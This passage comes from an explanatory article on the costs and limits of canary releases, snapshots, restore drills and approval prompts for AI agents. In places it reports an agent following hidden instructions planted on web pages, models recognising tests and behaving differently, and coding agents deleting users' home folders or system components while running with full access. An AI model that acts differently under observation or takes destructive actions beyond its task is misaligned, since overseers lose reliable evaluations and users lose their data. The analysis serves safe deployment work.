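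For 100 jobs and a *q* of 0.2, a clean result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 15%, rather than 3%. Checking every canary laptop for missing files after each job would lower the bound towards 3%.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) examines the same delay in ordinary prediction models. A canary comparison can use only predictions whose correct answers have arrived, so it always detects damage late. Conditions may also change while it runs. When retraining a model was counted as no worse than one wrong prediction, leaving out the canary gave better overall results on 11 of 13 datasets, probably because the canary held back improved models. This is a weak argument against canary releases for agents, because an agent's mistakes can do far more harm than one wrong prediction.

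### Errors that nobody measures

A canary comparison can detect only differences in the metrics the company tracks. If the company counts only lost files, it won't detect that a new version of the tidying agent puts tax documents in the wrong folders. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) explains that Google's canary system checks whether the new version is "meaningfully worse" than the old one, not whether it is healthy. This comparison therefore misses errors that both versions make.

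Averages can also hide a severe error. Suppose the old version wrongly deletes one file in each of 100 jobs, while the new one wrongly deletes 100 files in one job and none in the others. Both average one file per job, but the new version may have done one user serious harm. For this reason, Lindon and colleagues compare the whole range of results, including the worst ones.

Each extra measure tracked in a canary release can raise a false alarm. With 12 independent measures and a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. Google advises tracking perhaps a dozen measures at most and picking the ones that best reflect problems users would notice.

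### Machines and workloads outside the canary

The canary group may not include the kind of machine on which an agent fails. Even the screen's appearance can matter. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the screen for two of three attempts, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved every time fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's share fell by less, and Kimi 2.5's barely changed. The company should start with a random group and add some laptops with unusual screens, languages and drives.

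Some faults appear only when many agents run at once. A shared file server may handle 50 agents well but fail when 1,000 use it on a Monday morning. A canary of 50 agents would not reveal this, so the company has to test the server separately or widen the release gradually at busy times.

### Attackers and new hostile content

An accidental fault affects some share of jobs whether or not a canary is running, but an attacker can wait until the release is complete or attack only valuable targets. If five of the 1,000 owners can approve large payments, a random group of 50 has a 77% chance of including none of them. Even if the group includes one, the attacker has no reason to strike during the canary. The rule of three therefore gives no upper bound on the risk of a deliberate attack, and the company needs people to try to hijack the agent before release.

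The web also changes after a release. A version that passed its canary could follow hidden instructions on a page published a month later. The old version might have followed them too, in which case even a simultaneous comparison would have shown no difference. Gretz and colleagues similarly argue that in ordinary use, new tools and new user behaviour can make earlier checks inadequate. Monitoring therefore has to continue after everyone has the new version.

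### How live use differs from a test

A canary has a clear advantage over a test because its tasks are real. Gretz and colleagues compared about 2.2 million live requests to a model with five sets of recorded agent traffic, and no single set matched live use. The share of requests below a given length differed from live use by up to 13.5 percentage points in the closest set and up to 22.3 points in the least similar. These figures cover only the length of the text sent to the model, so the tasks themselves may differ by more.

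Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests. A canary release reduces this problem as long as nothing in the agent's instructions or environment reveals that it is in one.

### Who bears the harm

Real tasks also mean real harm, and the canary group gets it first. The expected cost is:

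number of jobs × chance of harm per job × cost of each harm

Suppose the new version loses a folder in 2% of jobs, and each loss costs the owner €50. The expected cost of 100 canary jobs is €100, compared with €2,000 if all 1,000 laptops ran the version for the same two weeks. The canary saves the other owners €1,900 but doesn't protect the 50 people in it.

Suppose the version also has a 1 in 10,000 chance per job of sending the company's customer list to a stranger, at a cost of €1 million. This risk adds €10,000 to the expected cost of the canary, a hundred times as much as the lost folders, but the canary has only a 1% chance of revealing it. Google's calculation of the harm from a canary leaves out incidents such as data leaks.

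A smaller canary group reduces the harm done before anyone notices a fault. If one task in 1,000 does harm and people take three days to notice the first case, a group running 5,000 tasks a day will do harm in about 15 more tasks during the delay. At 500 tasks a day, the number falls to one or two. But the smaller group takes about two days on average to produce its first failure, instead of about five hours.

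Asking for consent lets people refuse, make a backup first, or keep their most important files away from the agent, but it doesn't make the agent less likely to fail. People may also report problems sooner if they know what to look for, so they should be told what the agent can do and what damage the company will repair or pay for. Volunteers can't consent for the colleagues whose shared files the agent edits or the customers it emails. They may also be more careful than other users, which would make the results less representative.

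Limiting the canary to reversible tasks reduces the harm from each failure. If the agent can only move photos to the Recycle Bin, the owner may be able to undo a mistake in ten minutes instead of losing the photos, if they notice before the bin is emptied. For agents that change records or trigger actions in other systems, Lonkar suggests that shadow running or approving each action may be more suitable than letting them act freely. But the company learns little from 5,000 harmless drafts about what happens when the agent sends emails itself. It still needs a small, closely watched stage in which the agent sends emails, perhaps to a few recipients who have agreed to take part.

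## What do these protections cost?

A canary release still exposes its first users to the faults of a bad version. Snapshots, backups and approval prompts take a little disk space or time every day, even when nothing goes wrong. For most owners the disk space is cheap, and the time people spend and the work lost in a restore matter more.

### How much space snapshots need

A copy-on-write snapshot takes up more space as the owner or the agent overwrites or deletes the files in it. With one snapshot a day:

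space for old data ≈ data overwritten or deleted per day × days kept

If a laptop's owner overwrites or deletes 0.5 GB a day and keeps snapshots for 30 days, the snapshots take up about 15 GB, which is 3% of a 500 GB disk. Thirty full copies of the laptop's 300 GB of files would take up 9,000 GB.

A video editor whose software rewrites 200 GB a day would need 6,000 GB for the same 30 days. If the disk has 2,000 GB free, the snapshots fill it in ten days. The editor could keep snapshots of the working video for three days, which takes 600 GB, and put the smaller project files on a separate volume whose snapshots are kept longer. The original camera footage adds almost nothing to the snapshots because nobody changes it.

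Databases that rewrite the same data many times a day are sensitive to the schedule, since each snapshot can preserve another version.

| Machine | Old data per snapshot | Schedule | Space needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0.5 GB | Daily for 30 days | 15 GB |
| Video editor | 200 GB | Daily for 30 days | 6,000 GB |
| Video editor | 200 GB | Daily for 3 days | 600 GB |
| Database, all 10 GB rewritten every hour | 10 GB | Daily for 30 days | 300 GB |
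| The same database | 10 GB | Hourly for 30 days | 7,200 GB |

The total amount written to a disk can therefore be a poor guide to how much space snapshots use. Antipov (2026), in *37 ТБ мусора за три недели. OpenAI Codex незаметно убивает накопители пользователей* ("37 TB of junk in three weeks"), reports that diagnostic logging by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote about 1.8 TB a day. If a program wrote that much by overwriting a single 1 GB file, each daily snapshot would keep only 1 GB of it.

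### Slower and fuller disks

The delay depends on how the system saves the old data. Planarian's snapshots added 1–3% to the agents' working time, while Yan copied a whole folder, which made an installation 39% slower. LVM's extra copying slows only the first overwrite of each block after a snapshot.

Deleting old checkpoints takes time too. Nous Research says reclaiming the space can take tens of seconds if the store is large, so Hermes does it in the background, at most once a day by default.

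Copy-on-write also causes fragmentation, where parts of one file are scattered across the disk. Suppose a hard disk reads 200 MB a second and needs 10 milliseconds to move to a new place. A 1 GB file takes 5 seconds to read in one piece, but about 105 seconds in 10,000 scattered pieces. Solid-state drives have no moving parts, so they lose much less speed. On Btrfs, putting the pieces back together can break the sharing between the live file and its snapshots, so the disk has to store separate copies of the data they shared.

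When snapshots fill a disk, programs can no longer save their work, and a database may stop. Some systems avoid this by deleting old snapshots early, as Windows does with its restore points, but this leaves the owner with less protection than planned. An alert at 80% full is worth setting up with either kind of system.

### Why people leave them off

Nous Research says it made Hermes's checkpoints optional because most users never restore anything and the storage grows over time. In the first version, the clean-up tool did nothing, so the store could grow without limit. The store is now limited to 500 MB, which is 0.1% of a 500 GB disk, so storage is a much weaker reason than it was.

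Low use is a poor measure of a protection's value. Even if only one user in 200 restores a project each year, that user may recover a month of work. People are also unlikely to turn on an optional protection before their first accident.

OpenAI removed an undo command from Codex in two steps. A code change titled *chore: un-ship undo* first turned the feature off by default and disabled the command. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* continued to list the setting as stable but off by default. OpenAI then removed the hidden snapshots that undo relied on, on 27 April 2026 according to the code-change log in *Commit Graph* (2026). Old settings files still load, but undo now only reports that it is unavailable, and OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* doesn't list it.

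OpenAI gave no reason with the April change, and the available explanations are second-hand:

- Vaughan, in *Error Recovery and Rollback Patterns for Codex CLI*, writes that undo caused more problems than it solved.
- When ikereinez, in *Creating snapshots of previous states*, asked for automatic snapshots, another forum member recalled that few people had used undo and that OpenAI's staff had found it hard to maintain.
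- A user's post, */undo and Conversation Pollution in Codex*, cites OpenAI's Eric Traut as saying that people save their work with Git or ask Codex to reverse its own changes.

Git is a good substitute for snapshots if the user is a programmer who commits everything before each job, but it doesn't help someone whose agent is tidying a photo folder. Asking the agent to reverse its own changes means relying on the same agent that made the mistake.

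Vaughan (2026) reports in *AgentRewind and Recoverable Execution* that in August 2026, Codex's checkpoints could restore the conversation but not the files. Other makers have kept file recovery on. GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, takes a snapshot at the start of each interaction, and Claude Code also makes checkpoints automatically. Some companies can therefore manage the upkeep, although their snapshots may cover less than the ones Codex removed.

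### Lost work, drills and prompts

A restore can destroy good work. In Copilot CLI, rewinding deletes files created since the snapshot, and the user can't reverse the rewind. Suppose an agent does $100 of damage to a folder, and the owner then does three hours of work in it, worth $40 an hour. Restoring the whole folder would lose $120 of work to repair $100 of damage. Hermes can show the differences before a restore and bring back a single file, which avoids most of this loss.

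Restore drills take staff time. If two people spend three hours on a drill every quarter, at $60 an hour each, the company pays $1,440 a year. A nightly script like the one at DataTalks.Club is cheaper to run, but someone still has to write it and read its alerts. The script also can't test whether a new employee could find the right password during an emergency.

Approval prompts take up the owner's attention. In Waghmare and Sufi's inventory, 203 of 536 tools could change something, so asking before every change can produce many prompts. An owner who gets 200 a day and reads each for 15 seconds spends 50 minutes a day on them. If one in 10,000 of these actions is harmful, the owner sees a harmful one about once every 50 working days. After weeks of approving harmless requests, the owner is likely to approve the harmful one too, or to have turned the prompts off. Asking only about actions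 that the owner can't undo would leave fewer prompts to read.

Turning off all protections also has risks. OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who said this happened most often when Codex had full access, with no sandbox and no automatic review of its actions. The model deleted the user's home folder by mistake while trying to set up a temporary folder.

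### Slower security updates

A staged release delays fixes as well as faults. Under the tidying agent's rollout plan, a new version reaches the last 750 laptops after 51 days. If that version closes a security hole, attackers have 51 days to exploit the hole on those laptops. Publishing the fix may help them find the hole, since they can compare the old and new programs.

The company should release security fixes on a faster schedule. It could, for example, send each fix to 10 laptops for an hour, then 250 for four hours, then everyone. An hour is enough to reveal a crash like CrowdStrike's, but not damage to a photo folder that nobody opens for a week, so the company should keep its snapshots and continue checking after the release. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, it may be safer to stop the agent on every laptop until the fix arrives.

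A fix that changes only one check in the program is easier to test quickly than a new model that includes the fix, so the company should release the fix separately from the model.

### Deleted data that stays in snapshots

A snapshot also preserves data that the owner meant to delete. Suppose a customer asks the teapot shop to erase her address. The shop deletes it from the live database, but it keeps each monthly copy for a year, so the address stays in old copies for up to a year.

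European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, accepts that the data may stay in backups until newer copies replace it. It advises organisations to tell people clearly what will happen to their backed-up data and to put it "beyond use", so that nobody uses it for another purpose in the meantime.

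If the shop restores a backup from before the erasure request, the customer's address returns to the live database. The shop needs a list of erasure requests, stored outside the backups, to repeat the deletions after a restore. The list shouldn't become another copy of the data, and a customer number for each request is usually enough.

Under write-once retention, even an administrator can't delete a copy early. Long retention helps an owner who finds damage late, but it gives an intruder more old personal data to steal. One compromise is to keep product prices for a year and customer records for a shorter fixed period.

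If an agent writes a password or access key into a project file and then removes it, a copy may survive in a snapshot or shadow repository. Anyone who can read that copy can use the password or key. The owner should cancel it, which makes every old copy useless, and create a new one.

### When is a snapshot worth taking?

A snapshot is worth taking when it costs less than the loss it can be expected to avert:

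cost of snapshot < chance of damage × loss averted

For example, if one action in 10,000 does damage and a successful restore averts a $5,000 loss, a snapshot before an action is worth up to 1/10,000 × $5,000 = $0.50.

That figure assumes every restore works and costs nothing. If a share *r* of restores succeed, and each attempt costs *A* in staff time and lost work, the limit becomes:

cost of snapshot < chance of damage × (*r* × loss averted − *A*)

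| Restores that succeed | Limit if attempts are free | Limit if each attempt costs $500 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.50 | $0.45 |
| 60% | $0.30 | $0.25 |
| 20% | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| 10% | $0.05 | $0 |

Storage usually costs far less than these limits. A snapshot that holds 10 MB of old data for a month costs a tenth of a cent if storage is $0.10 per GB a month. The restore drills cost more, about 3 cents per action when $1,440 is spread over 50,000 actions a year. They are still worth it if they raise the success rate from 20% to 60%, because that adds 20 cents to the value of each snapshot.

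The rule also shows how often to take snapshots. If a job has 50 actions, one snapshot before the job is worth up to about $25. A second snapshot halfway through mostly saves the agent from repeating good work. If that work is worth $20, a snapshot before the next action is worth at most 1/10,000 × $20, or 0.2 cents, so saving before every action makes sense only when each snapshot is almost free.

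The chance of damage is the least certain number in the calculation, because a rate can't be calculated from published accidents. An owner can instead work out how often damage must occur for the protection to pay for itself. With a cost of 3 cents, a 60% success rate and free attempts, that rate is one damaging action in 100,000. The size of the loss is also uncertain. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger puts the cost of one accident with Codex above $10,000. Nobody has confirmed that report, and only the part of a loss that a restore would have averted should count.

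An average also understates the harm of a loss the owner couldn't survive. If the teapot shop would close after losing its orders, it is reasonable to pay more for protection than the rule allows, just as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim.

The rule works better for accidents than for attacks. An intruder chooses when to attack and may delete the snapshots first, so neither the chance of damage nor the success rate stays fixed. When planning for attacks, the owner should value only the copies an intruder can't reach.

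### Using a disposable machine

It is often cheaper to give the agent a temporary machine with copies of the files it needs. The owner reviews the results, copies out the good ones and deletes the machine. If the agent erases the home folder on that machine, the owner loses an hour of the agent's work but still has the original files.

According to OpenAI, the cloud version of Codex runs in containers that can't access the user's own computer. It can download software during setup, but by default the agent then works offline. Before the agent starts, Codex removes any passwords and keys supplied for setup, so the agent can't copy them into its results.

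OpenAI's review screen lets a user accept or reject an agent's changes all at once, by file, or by part of a file. If the agent edits 30 files and damages two, the user can keep its edits to the other 28.

Suppose the temporary machine costs $0.10 an hour and the owner, whose time costs $60 an hour, spends five minutes checking an hour-long job. Protecting the job then costs $5.10, nearly all of it for the review. This is well below the $25 limit for a 50-action job, although a single snapshot would cost less. If the owner would have checked the work anyway, the extra cost is only $0.10. Either way, there is no live system to restore after a mistake.

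A separate Git branch or worktree (a second working copy of the project) has even less overhead, and Vaughan notes that the Codex app creates a worktree for each task. But these separate only the project's files, so an agent with full access to the laptop can still delete the home folder from inside a worktree.

A disposable machine suits work that produces files, such as code, reports or a cleaned-up products.csv. Before copying that file back, the owner still has to notice if 100 good rows are missing. A disposable machine is less useful for answering customers or placing orders, because that work is meant to have an effect outside the machine.
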